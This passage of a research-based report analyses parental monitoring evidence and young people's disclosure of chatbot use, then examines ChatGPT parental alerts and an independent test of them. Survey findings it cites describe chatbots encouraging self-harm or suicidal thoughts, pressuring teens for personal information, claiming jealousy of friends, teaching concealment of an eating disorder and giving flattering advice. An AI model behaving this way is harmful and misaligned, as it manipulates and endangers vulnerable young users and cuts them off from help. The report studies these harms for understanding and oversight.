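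The first explanation got no support. Teenagers who reported more monitoring were no more likely to say their parents knew about their substance use. The odds ratios were between 0.79 and 0.93, where 1 means no difference, and none was statistically distinguishable from 1.

This comparison could include only teenagers who had used a substance. In *Parental monitoring deters teen substance use* (Dolan, 2024), 3.6% of the sample (about 160 teenagers) had done so in the past 30 days, and 31% of those (about 50) said their parents knew. With so few users, the study could easily have missed a modest link.

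Deterrence could also hide such a link. Suppose two boys have equally watchful mothers. One doesn't drink because he expects to get caught. The other drinks at the house of a friend whose parents are away for the weekend, and his mother never finds out. Only the second boy enters the comparison, so watchful mothers look ineffective at discovering drinking, even though he drank only because his friend's house was empty.

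The second explanation did get support. Some teenagers reported occasions when they had planned to use a substance, or had a chance to, but didn't because their parents got in the way or would have found out. Pelham and colleagues calculated that if all those occasions had led to use, 1.4 times as many teenagers would have used a substance.

The published percentages give rough counts, assuming that both cover the same period. About 160 teenagers had used a substance. For the total to be 1.4 times as large, about 65 others must have used no substance yet reported at least one occasion when their parents had stopped them. Counting them as users would raise the total to about 225, or from 3.6% to 5% of the sample. A teenager who drank on one weekend and held back on another wouldn't change the result, because she already counts as a user.

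So the 40% increase is about 1.4 percentage points. It would be that large only if all 65 would have gone ahead without their parents as a factor. That is unlikely, because a girl who has a chance to try a vape may also dislike the smell or lose her nerve.

People are not very reliable judges of why they didn't do something. A boy who never wanted the beer may have told his friends that his mother would be furious, because it was an easy excuse, and later remember it as the reason. A question that mentions parents also makes them an obvious answer. But the method misses teenagers whose parents deterred them from going to parties at all, because they had no refusal to report. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 1.4.

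The calculation also combines two kinds of prevention. Parents who "would have found out" deterred their child, while parents who "got in the way" may just have been at home or refused to drive to the party. And because it compares parents as they are with parents who stop nothing, it doesn't show what a mother who already waits up would gain by also searching her son's bag.

### Does behavior change when monitoring changes?

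An earlier study with a stronger design, *Parental Knowledge/Monitoring and Adolescent Substance Use* (Pelham, Tapert and colleagues, 2023), followed 8,780 Americans aged 10 to 16 during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. They completed up to seven surveys, five to eleven weeks apart. During that year, lockdowns, remote schooling and changes in parents' work repeatedly altered how much parents and children saw of each other, often for reasons unrelated to the child.

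The researchers used a technique called *first differencing*, which subtracts each family's previous answers from its current ones. A simplified version starts with an equation for a teenager's substance use at one survey:

*use* = *b* × *monitoring* + *stable family differences* + *everything else*

The same equation applies at the next survey. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

*change in use* = *b* × *change in monitoring* + *change in everything else*

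Looking at the change between the two surveys removes the effects of stable differences between girls. Suppose that living near a shop that sells alcohol to children adds three percentage points to a girl's risk of drinking in both June and August. It then contributes nothing to the change in her risk. The same is true of her parents' education, her genes and any other stable characteristic, measured or not, as long as its effect on drinking stays the same between the two surveys.

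The researchers checked this against 51 characteristics recorded before the pandemic, such as family conflict and the child's impulsivity. Some correlated strongly with how much monitoring a family had (up to 0.49), but none had a correlation above 0.05 with *changes* in monitoring.

Among participants who had not been using anything, about 2.3% reported use at the next survey if monitoring stayed the same, compared with about 2.7% if it fell by one standard deviation. Among those who had been using something, 71% reported no use at the next survey if monitoring stayed the same, compared with about 75% if it rose by one standard deviation. The 71% is so high because most of the reported use was on only one or two days in the month, so "stopping" often meant that a child who had tried a drink once had not had another.

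These differences are small, but they were similar or larger when the researchers adjusted for ten things that could have changed between surveys, such as stress and money problems. They are also better evidence of cause than a comparison between families, in which 6.4% of the least monitored tenth had used something, compared with 2.4% of the most monitored tenth.

The main problem is what the study counted as monitoring. Participants answered four questions about the past week:

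- how often their parents knew where they were
- how often they knew how to reach their parents when home alone
- how often they talked with their parents about the coming day
- how often they ate dinner together

The first question measures knowledge rather than monitoring, a confusion that Stattin and Kerr had criticized in 2000. The third is close to a question about disclosure. None is about checking a phone, setting a curfew or asking where someone has been. Pelham, Tapert and colleagues report in their *Supplementary Material* that the question about knowing where the child was had the strongest link with substance use. A girl who tells her father more than usual in a month when she isn't drinking would produce this result even if he never checks on her. The study therefore supports disclosure about as well as it supports monitoring.

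First differencing also doesn't show which change came first. Pelham and colleagues think it unlikely that parents would give up on monitoring within weeks of what was often a single drink, but parents can know less without giving up, because a boy who goes drinking has an immediate reason to be vague about where he is. The questions about substance use covered the past 30 days and those about monitoring only the past week, so some of the drinking came before the monitoring that is meant to explain it.

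The 2024 study isn't independent confirmation. It used the same national cohort and covered the same four topics, and its survey took place in May 2021, the same month as the last of the seven pandemic surveys. Many teenagers probably took part in both studies.

### Twins and boys in trouble with the law

Alexander, Freis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating longitudinal relationships between parental monitoring and substance use*, followed 670 Colorado twins for up to two years. The twins used a phone app to answer questions about alcohol and cannabis roughly every week and about parental monitoring every two months. At age 14, twins who reported more monitoring drank less (a correlation of −0.29) and used less cannabis (−0.24). But twins whose monitoring declined more steeply up to age 18 did not show a reliably steeper rise in drinking or cannabis use.

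Alexander and colleagues suggest that monitoring and substance use may not be causally related, at least among ordinary teenagers in this age group. Their results don't support a claim that strong. The correlation between the two trends was −0.12 for alcohol, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.02, and the result for cannabis was almost the same. Both correlations are negative, as they would be if monitoring were protective, and the intervals only just include zero. This study could well have missed an effect as small as the one in the pandemic study.

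The two studies also examined different kinds of change. The twin study tested whether long-term trends go together, while the pandemic study looked for ups and downs over a few weeks. A girl may tell her parents less and drink more each year simply because she is growing up. The twin study also had the same measurement problem, since its repeated questions were all about what parents *know*, such as where the twins go at night.

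The app also recorded the twins' locations, which the researchers hoped would measure monitoring without relying on anyone's opinion, but how much of the night twins spent at home was almost unrelated to how much they said their parents knew (0.04 at age 14). A parent may know, for example, that a son is sleeping at a friend's house. Twins who increasingly stayed out at night did tend to use more cannabis, but the study did not test whether parents who could see this would have been able to do anything about it.

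Vaughan, Speck and colleagues, in *Longitudinal associations of parental monitoring and delinquent peer affiliation*, avoided the problem with knowledge by asking about solicitation and monitoring rules. They surveyed 1,095 boys who had been in trouble with the law, aged 13 to 17 at the start, every six months for three years, and measured how delinquent the boys' friends were. Boys whose parents monitored them more closely had less delinquent friends overall, but changes within the same family rarely predicted anything. When parents asked more questions than usual, their sons later had more delinquent friends, and when friends became more delinquent, parents later had fewer rules.

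The study doesn't establish that asking questions drives boys toward bad company, since a mother may start asking because she has noticed a new friend she doesn't like, some time before her son would describe that friend as delinquent in a survey. But the study doesn't support deterrence either, in a group where parents would badly want it to work. These boys had already broken the law despite the risk of arrest, so perhaps the risk of a parent finding out made little difference to them. Parents may also find it easier to deter a boy from drinking on a particular night than from having a delinquent friend.

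### Who responds to being asked?

*Revisiting Parental Monitoring* (Laird, Marrero and Sentse, 2010) reports a more encouraging result from 218 younger American adolescents, who were 11 on average. Those who said at 11 that their parents asked a lot of questions behaved less antisocially at 12, after accounting for their earlier behavior, but only if they spent a lot of time unsupervised and didn't much believe in their parents' authority.

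Deterrence should probably matter most for children who are often unsupervised and don't accept their parents' rules. A boy who is never alone has few chances to shoplift, and one who thinks his parents are entitled to forbid it may need no further reason not to. But a boy who is alone every afternoon and thinks the rules are stupid may still behave if he expects his mother to ask what he did. This can work even if he wouldn't answer honestly, because he may find it unpleasant to lie to her.

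The pandemic study found a similar pattern. Among participants who were already using a substance, a rise in monitoring was much more strongly linked with stopping for those with a history of conditions such as attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder or conduct disorder (about 18 percentage points, against 3 for the others). Only 8% of all participants had such a history, and few of those were using anything, so the exact size of the difference is unreliable.

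Both results come from small subgroups, and Laird and colleagues compared different families with one another. The justice-involved boys probably also had plenty of unsupervised time and little respect for authority, and their parents' questions didn't help them. But they were older, and an 11-year-old may still believe that a parent who asks will find out.

*Associations of Parental Monitoring and Behavioral Control with Substance Use* (Pinquart and Reeg, 2025) is the largest summary of the evidence, combining 571 studies with about two million participants. The table shows how four measures were related to substance use at the same time, and how well each predicted later changes in use. Negative numbers mean less use.

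| What the studies measured | Link with current use | Link with later change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Parental knowledge | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Adolescent disclosure | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Behavioral control, such as rules | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Solicitation | −0.12 | −0.02 (n.s.) |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

Pinquart and Reeg conclude that parents should encourage disclosure rather than ask questions. The figures in the last column support them on solicitation, although those figures come from far fewer results than the ones for knowledge. But rules predicted later substance use about as well as disclosure did. A ten o'clock curfew can work even if parents learn nothing from it, either by keeping a boy away from the part of the party where people get drunk or by making him expect trouble if he comes home late. The meta-analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

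It also found that substance use predicted later declines in monitoring and control as strongly as monitoring and control predicted later declines in substance use (−0.08 both ways). Most of the longitudinal results it combined probably mix differences between families with changes within them.

Deterrence depends on whether the young person expects to get caught, and hardly any of this research measured that. It also provides little evidence about surveillance. UC San Diego's profile of William Pelham, who led the two Pelham studies, lists two funded projects on tracking adolescents' locations by smartphone, one running until 2027 and the other until 2030. These projects should come closer to the situation of a father who can read a chat log.

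So some parents probably prevent some drinking without learning about it. The effect appears small on average, and nobody has shown how much of it comes from fear of discovery.

### Deliberate misuse of AI

Whether deterrence works for AI use depends on the kind of harm. The threat of discovery can stop someone only if she knows the act is forbidden, chooses whether to do it, and expects somebody to find out.

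All of this can apply to a student whose teacher has banned chatbots for an essay. He knows the rule, and he has to decide to open the chatbot and paste in the question. If the teacher sometimes asks students to explain their essays in person, he may decide using the chatbot isn't worth the risk. An employee who is tempted to paste customers' records into a chatbot is in much the same position if she knows her company logs what she sends. In both cases the overseer could prevent misuse without ever catching anyone.

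But AI use is easier to move elsewhere than drinking is. A boy who can't drink at home needs another place, some alcohol and usually some company, while the employee only needs her own phone. If her company's log shows no customer records for a month, she may have stopped sharing them, or she may have switched to a chatbot the company can't see. The estimate for substance use assumes that drinking prevented by parents didn't happen somewhere else. A company that made the same assumption about its own logs could badly overestimate how much it had prevented.

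Deterrence can also make it harder to help those it doesn't deter, because fear of the penalty keeps some of them silent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 teenagers would use a certain companion app, and 30 of them would have a frightening conversation. Twenty of those teenagers would tell a parent and 10 would deal with it alone. Now suppose all the parents threaten to take away the phone of anyone who uses the app. Only 200 teenagers use it and 20 have a frightening conversation, but just 5 of those 20 tell a parent. The threat has prevented 10 frightening conversations, but the number of teenagers who deal with one alone has risen from 10 to 15. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the conversations are and how much a parent could have helped.

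### Harm that nobody chose

Deterrence is much less likely to work in Nora's case. She wasn't forbidden to write to the chatbot, and she never faced a clear moment of decision, as she would if somebody offered her a vape. By the time the conversation had become dangerous, she was too upset to consider what her father would think.

If she had known that her father read her chats, she might not have started chatting. That would have prevented this conversation, but also the harmless ones, and she may have had nobody else to talk to at that hour. Or she might have written more guardedly and left out how bad she felt, so that neither her father nor the company's software would have had much to notice. Studies of drinking can't show which is more likely, because a teenager who holds back from drinking doesn't usually give up a source of comfort.

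A user who doesn't recognize the harm is even harder to deter. A teenager who feels understood when a chatbot agrees that nobody would miss him has no reason to think he is doing anything he should hide. An employee who acts on a convincing but false answer about tax law doesn't know that her manager could find a mistake. If she expects a review, she might check the answer first, so monitoring can discourage carelessness. But it helps only if she can find the error by checking.

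Restricting when a child can use a phone doesn't depend on the child recognizing danger. If phones in Nora's house stayed in the kitchen overnight, she couldn't have had that conversation in bed, even if she saw no danger in it and her father never read any of it, though she could still have had it in the afternoon.

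## Whom do people tell about their AI use, and what do they hide?

Telling someone that you use AI is different from telling them that it caused harm. Nora's father might know for years that she talks to a chatbot at night without ever hearing about a night like Tuesday, when its replies frightened her. Most of the evidence is about the first kind of disclosure, and much less is about the second.

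### What parents don't know

The Pew Research Center found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, while 51% of parents think their teen does. McClain and colleagues report that only 18% of the parents said their teen did not use chatbots, and about three in ten weren't sure. The 13-point gap could therefore consist entirely of parents who weren't sure, so it doesn't by itself show that teenagers are hiding their use. Some of the parents who said yes were presumably wrong, in which case more than 13% of parents had a teen whose chatbot use they didn't know about.

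The two percentages also can't show whether any teenagers deliberately hid their use. Roughly four in ten parents had never talked with their teen about chatbots. A teenager whose parents have never raised the subject may not think to mention using ChatGPT, just as he might not think to mention using a search engine.

Similarly, 44% of the 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 surveyed for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) said that no parent had talked with them about using AI safely.

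Teenagers may also have noticed what their parents approve of. In the Pew survey, about eight in ten parents were comfortable with their teen using a chatbot to search for information, but fewer than a third with casual conversation and only 18% with emotional support or advice. A teenager who wants to avoid an argument can mention using a chatbot for homework and leave out the more personal conversations. Her parents would then know that she uses a chatbot but have the wrong idea of what she uses it for.

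Parents in Australia were much more likely to know about their child's use of a general AI assistant than of a companion app. For *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 for the country's online safety regulator, and asked a parent of each child which AI tools the child had used. A parent knew for 85% of the children who had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, but for only 43% of those who had used a companion app.

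Familiarity probably explains part of the difference. Most of the parents (87%) had used an assistant, but only 5% had used a companion. When a child had used an assistant, 87% of parents who had used one knew about it, compared with 55% of those who hadn't. The simpler explanation seems to be that a parent who uses ChatGPT recognizes it on a child's screen and mentions it, though children may be more secretive with parents who avoid AI.

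The 43% may even be too high. The researchers recruited the children through their parents, and they acknowledge that a child who was hiding a companion app from a parent might have hidden it in the survey too. They would then have counted that child as a non-user and not recorded that the parent was unaware. The figure is also imprecise because only about 150 children said they had used a companion.

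### Asking a chatbot for help and telling nobody

A parent who knows about the homework may not know about the use that matters most in Nora's case. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). Of those surveyed, 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 63.3% of these users had told nobody.

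*Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), RAND's announcement of the study, reports that the share using chatbots had risen from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. It was now about the same as the share who had received counseling from a mental health professional (19.8%).

Young people who told someone about using AI chatbots for mental health advice told friends more often than trusted adults. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that 28.0% told friends and 16.4% told trusted adults, including parents, teachers and physicians. The article's wording suggests these are percentages of the users who told someone, but then more than half of that group would have told neither a friend nor a trusted adult, which is hard to believe. The figures make more sense as percentages of all users, with some telling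 both. On that reading, about one user in six told a trusted adult.

This is weaker evidence of a failure of oversight than it first appears, partly because the sample includes young adults. Those aged 18 to 21 were considerably more likely to use chatbots this way than 12- to 14-year-olds, and a 20-year-old who doesn't tell her mother where she gets advice is not escaping supervision. The disclosure percentages also come from only about 190 users, and about four in ten people invited to take the survey didn't complete it.

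Most users also knew of no harm to report, since 91.7% rated the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warn that these ratings may reflect flattering replies rather than good advice. Still, a boy who found the advice useful may not have mentioned it for the same reason he wouldn't mention a helpful article.

Others may use chatbots partly because they don't have to tell anyone. Psychiatric News' *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that chatbots may spare users the stigma of telling adults or peers. But many users had adults to talk to. Young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely to use a chatbot for it (1.89 times the odds).

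People who use chatbots for mental health support may not tell even their therapist. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed 73 Belgian psychology students aged 18 to 27 who had used chatbots for this purpose. Of the 42 who were or had been in therapy, 35 had not told their therapist about their chatbot use.

Half of those 42 students had already finished therapy. Some of them probably didn't start using chatbots for mental health until afterward, since few of the 73 had done so for more than a year. But only seven students had told a therapist, so at least 14 of the 21 still in therapy had not.

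The students may have thought their chatbot use was too minor to mention to a therapist. More than two-thirds of the 73 students rarely used a chatbot for mental health, and about four in five typically spent no more than 15 minutes on a conversation. Fear of punishment is an unlikely reason for not telling a therapist.

### Reporting a bad exchange

Hinduja and Patchin (2026) surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about harm from chatbots. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that 47.1% of those who used chatbots had experienced at least one kind of harm. Chatbots had asked 32.3% for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable, and 23.1% had felt manipulated or pressured. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* adds that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged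 suicidal thoughts.

The review, however, presents these figures as percentages of all the adolescents rather than of users. Only about 60% had used a chatbot, so 47.1% of the whole sample would mean that nearly four in five users had experienced harm. Gallagher's version is more plausible. Gallagher also reports that 85% used chatbots for entertainment, which must be a percentage of users, so the harm figures probably are too.

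Younger teenagers seem to be at greater risk. *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, an announcement from Hinduja's employer, Florida Atlantic University, notes that 13-year-olds reported several harms, including pressure to reveal secrets, more often than older teenagers.

Other surveys give much lower totals. Herbert and colleagues found that 20% of Australian users had had a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. In the Common Sense Media survey, 17% of chatbot users said that a chatbot had said or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. The surveys covered different ages and countries and counted different things. A chatbot asking for a home address might count as harm in the first survey, but a child answering the Common Sense Media survey might not consider it "not OK".

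These totals don't measure how many young people told anyone. Two of the surveys asked about that separately, and the table compares their results with those of the study by McBain and colleagues.

| Survey | Who answered | What they could have told | How many told |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | Americans aged 12–21 who had used a chatbot for mental health advice | That they used it | About 37% told anyone |
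| Herbert and colleagues | Australians aged 10–17 whom an AI tool had made feel something negative | How they were feeling | 63% told a real person at least some of the time, 6% every time |
| Common Sense Media | Americans aged 9–17 to whom a chatbot had said or shown something "not OK" | What happened the last time | 33% told a trusted adult |

The Common Sense Media figure comes closest to what an overseer wants to know. Among the young people who had seen something that wasn't OK, 53% had not told a trusted adult about the latest occasion, and 14% preferred not to say. So between 33% and 47% had told one, depending on how many of the 14% did. Only about 140 children answered this question, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

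The Australian figure of 63% is much higher, but it includes children who told anyone, even a friend, about any one bad experience with a chatbot. Common Sense Media's 33% includes only those who told an adult about the most recent one. The Australian question also covered milder experiences. The most common negative feeling was confusion, followed by annoyance, frustration or anger, and children can complain about a confusing answer without much embarrassment.

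Common Sense Media didn't record how serious the content was, either. A child who sees a swear word may reasonably decide it isn't worth mentioning. The share of dangerous conversations like Nora's that go unreported could therefore be higher or lower than half.

In Australia, 73% of 10- to 12-year-olds who had a negative feeling told a real person at least some of the time, compared with 59% of teenagers. Parents whose child told them about every upsetting video at age ten may not notice when the child stops telling them.

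Young people can also report a problem to the company that runs the chatbot, but many don't know how. In the Australian survey, 52% of users were unsure how many of the tools they had used offered a way to report content, and 16% thought none did. Even among users who had experienced a potentially harmful interaction, only half knew of a reporting option on any of their tools. A report might lead the company to fix the fault, but it wouldn't necessarily bring the child any help.

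### Why young people might say nothing

Netsafe's *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) comes closest to asking why people hide their AI use. Netsafe, a New Zealand online safety organization, and two partners surveyed 1,202 people aged 13 to 24, nearly all under 18, and asked what might stop them from seeking help if something went wrong with AI. The most common answers were worry about getting into trouble, embarrassment, and the belief that adults wouldn't understand the technology. Other options included that the problem might not be serious enough, that they would rather handle it themselves, and that people might overreact.

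These reasons are mostly familiar from research on families, except the one about technology. A mother may have had a secret boyfriend as a teenager, but if she has never used a companion app, she has no similar experience to draw on when her son says a chatbot has upset him. He may expect to have to explain what the app is before he can talk about what happened.

When asked whom they would go to first if something went wrong, 31% of respondents chose a parent or caregiver, 24% chose a friend, and another 24% said nobody or weren't sure. Netsafe's conclusion that about two-thirds of young people would not seek help from adults goes too far, because someone who tells a friend first may tell a parent later. The question was also hypothetical, and "something went wrong" could mean a scam or a fake nude image as easily as a disturbing conversation. The respondents chose to take part, and 70%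 were female, so the percentages may not hold for young New Zealanders in general.

Netsafe's list of obstacles didn't include losing the chatbot, although some respondents may have counted that as getting into trouble. For someone who depends on a chatbot for comfort, losing it could be the worst consequence of telling anyone. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of AI companions. The posts describe guilt, obligation and grief, even among users who knew they were talking to software. A girl whose father blocks the app may feel that he is ending a friendship.

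Namvarpour and colleagues did not study whether users who are attached to a chatbot tell their parents less. People who write on Reddit about their attachment also probably feel it more strongly than most.

Some replies could also discourage a child from confiding in anyone else. In the Australian survey, 5% of users said that an AI tool had suggested it was the only "person" who really understood them, and 3% said that one had claimed to be jealous of the time they spent with friends or family. Berkane and colleagues found a more direct case among the parents' posts they analyzed, in which a chatbot had given a child ways to conceal an eating disorder. This advice made the disorder harder to notice, even though the child may not have tried to hide the chatbot itself.

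Some young people tell the chatbot instead of a person. Among Australian children who had felt something negative because of an AI tool, 46% had at least sometimes told the tool how they were feeling. Of all child users, 12% had told an AI tool things they had told nobody else. Thorn, an organization that works against the sexual exploitation of children, reports that some young people also turn to chatbots after online sexual interactions to disclose what happened.

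It isn't clear that these conversations replace conversations with adults. A girl may practice a difficult sentence on a chatbot before saying it to her mother. In the Common Sense Media survey, 73% of children said they would go to a trusted adult first with a question about their health or body, and 12% would ask a chatbot first. Among children who used AI every day, 27% would ask a chatbot first, but they may have had less helpful adults around them to begin with.

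Finally, young people can't report a harm that they don't recognize, and surveys are bad at detecting such harms because they rely on the same judgment. Common Sense Media, for example, asked only about content that the child *felt* wasn't OK. Many children also trust chatbots too much to question what they read. Only 35% knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones.

Berkane and colleagues describe a parent who found encouragement toward suicide in a daughter's chat history. The daughter might have been ashamed of it, afraid of losing the chatbot, or unaware that anything was wrong. The parent would need to respond differently in each case, but might not be able to tell from the chat history alone which it was.

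None of these studies directly tests whether fear, shame, attachment or failure to recognize harm stops young people from reporting a bad exchange with a chatbot. Netsafe's respondents said only what they thought would stop them.

### Hiding AI at work and in education

Adults often have a reason to hide their AI use even when nothing has gone wrong, because other people may think less of them for it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Fifty-seven percent of the employees said they hid their AI use and presented AI-generated work as their own.

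The employees themselves described this as hiding, so it is evidence of secrecy, unlike the gap between parents and teenagers in the Pew survey. It doesn't show that they were hiding anything serious. For example, an employee conceals her AI use but harms nobody if she lets her manager believe she wrote a polite email unaided.

In the same survey, 56% of employees said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. That figure doesn't show how many of them told a manager. An employee can also report a mistake without mentioning the chatbot. If she admits only that she put the wrong tax rate on an invoice, her manager can correct the invoice, but he won't learn that the chatbot gave her the wrong rate and may be giving it to her colleagues too.

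Employees have some reason to fear the consequences of admitting AI use. Schilke and Reimann, in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), ran 13 experiments in which participants judged people such as professors, supervisors, analysts and designers. Participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed AI use than in those who didn't. This held whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and different wordings did not prevent it. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

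Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it, which gives users a reason to admit it. Whether that reason is enough depends on how likely they think exposure is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee loses 2 points of her manager's trust if she admits using AI and 5 if she is exposed. If she thinks the chance of exposure is one in ten, she loses only half a point on average by staying silent. Admitting it would be the better choice only if she put the chance above 40%. The manager of the factory with the chemical spill faced the same kind of choice.

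These experiments concern admitting to AI use, not reporting harm. An employee who says she caught a chatbot's false answer in time reveals that she used AI, but also that she checked the answer. Her manager might trust her more as a result. The penalty may also shrink as more managers use AI themselves.

In *Addressing student non-compliance in AI use declarations* (2024), Gonsalves studied a rule at King's Business School in London requiring students to declare their AI use when they submit coursework. Up to 74% did not comply. In surveys and interviews, students mentioned fear of academic consequences, unclear guidelines, inconsistent enforcement and the behavior of other students.

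Fear of a lower grade is clearly a reason for students to hide their AI use, but some may leave the declaration blank without meaning to deceive anyone. For example, a student who used AI to correct his grammar may not know whether that counts. Clearer instructions could help him, but they would not reassure a student who thinks an honest declaration will lower her grade.

That fear can also keep a university from learning about harm. If a chatbot invents a source for a student's essay, he can't report this without revealing that he used the chatbot. If he expects to lose marks for using it, he will probably delete the reference and say nothing, and another student may get the same invented source.

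## What do chatbot alerts and parental controls detect?

If a teenager tells nobody about a frightening exchange, the company that runs the chatbot could still alert a parent. OpenAI has offered these alerts for ChatGPT since September 2025, and outsiders have tested how well they work.

### From a message to a notification

A parent gets notifications only after linking accounts with their teenager. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either of them can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. A teenager can link to only one parent, so the other parent won't get notifications directly.

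Software then looks for warning signs in what the teenager writes. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the company's general detection tools, which include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists. Trained staff review flagged conversations in context, because software can mistake a line from a story for a real threat. For self-harm and disordered eating, OpenAI sends a notification only if the reviewers find a serious concern. Notifications about violence may follow a different process.

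Nora's father would get an email, a text message or an alert on his phone that briefly describes the type of concern and might suggest where to find help. Strangers review her messages, but the notification to her father wouldn't include any of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff can't give him the transcript.

Nora can unlink the accounts whenever she likes. Her father would find out, but he would get no more safety notifications.

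When OpenAI launched parental controls on September 29, 2025, the notifications covered only signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). On July 13, 2026, OpenAI extended them to cover cases where it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It said it did not intend them to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger.

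On August 18, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also promised notifications related to eating disorders. By late November, the company was gradually introducing notifications for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over serious concerns about violence.

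These categories leave out much, including sexual role-play, growing dependence on the chatbot, and bad advice. They also cover what the teenager might do, not what the chatbot wrote. If Nora had been using ChatGPT, her father might have learned of a concern about self-harm, but not that the chatbot had agreed that nobody would miss her.

Other companies have given parents different tools. In March 2025 Character.AI introduced a weekly email showing how much time a teenager spent on the service and with which characters, but not what the teenager wrote. That November it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to block its AI characters and see the broad topics their teenagers discussed with the characters. When Google opened its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 in 2025, it let parents switch the chatbot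 off through Family Link, its parental control app.

A record of time spent with a chatbot doesn't depend on what the teenager writes. It could have shown Nora's father that she used one for two hours on Tuesday, but not that anything had gone wrong.

### Why many alarms are false

Software that screens many users for a rare danger can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts, and that in a given month 100 of them are in serious danger and all write about it to the chatbot. The software flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

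One percent of the other 99,900 teenagers is 999. So the software flags 90 teenagers who are in danger and 999 who aren't, and only about 8% of its flags are correct. In general, the share of correct flags is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of teenagers in danger, *s* is the share of those whom the software flags, and *f* is the share of the others whom it flags by mistake. Here *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.01. If *p* were ten times as high, the same software would be right about 48% of the time.

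Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they will also dismiss some real ones. The table compares three ways of handling the same flags.

| What the company does | Correct notifications | False notifications | Share correct | Teenagers in danger whose parents hear nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends every flag to parents | 90 | 999 | 8% | 10 |
| Lenient review (passes 90% of correct flags, 5% of false ones) | 81 | 50 | 62% | 19 |
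| Strict review (passes 60% of correct flags, 1% of false ones) | 54 | 10 | 84% | 46 |

Strict review falsely alarms 40 fewer families than lenient review, but it misses 27 more teenagers in danger. OpenAI said when it introduced the notifications that it would rather alert a parent when there was no real danger than stay silent. Few parents choosing between strict and lenient review would disagree. But if the company notified parents of every flag, it would needlessly frighten about 11 families for each one with a child in danger, and parents might stop taking the notifications seriously.

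Some false alarms may still do good. A lonely girl who was never in danger may be glad that her father asked, though a boy who was writing a crime story is more likely to be annoyed.

The real figures aren't public. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed several unknowns, including how many families had linked accounts, how long notifications took to arrive and how often the system failed to send one.

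### What happened when testers posed as teenagers

Torney and Radesky were writing for the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media. In October 2026 the institute published its own test, *ChatGPT for Teens*. It had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and August, before the launch. From August 25 to September 28 it ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts.

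A comparison like this can show that ChatGPT's behavior changed, but not that the new teen features caused the change. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may also have altered the underlying model during those weeks.

In a separate test of the notifications, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each one to a parent's account. The testers played four teenagers in crisis, one of them suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers were explicit about the danger from the first few exchanges. No parent's account received a notification.

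Notifications did arrive for two accounts that the testers had used for weeks to run the institute's standard mental health prompts.

| Account | Prompts | Prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource | Notifications | When they arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| After the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the subject |

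The second row made headlines such as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which makes the system sound worse than this part of the test showed. All 450 prompts came from one account, and 199 of them didn't call for a crisis resource. Some of the other 251 concerned conditions such as psychosis, which the notifications don't cover. A parent also doesn't need a separate alert for each prompt. This parent's account got one alert about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, both fairly quickly.

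Neither notification gave the time of the conversation, and the parent's account received no further notifications even though the testers kept writing about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A father who got the first notification and had a reassuring talk with his daughter might think the matter had ended.

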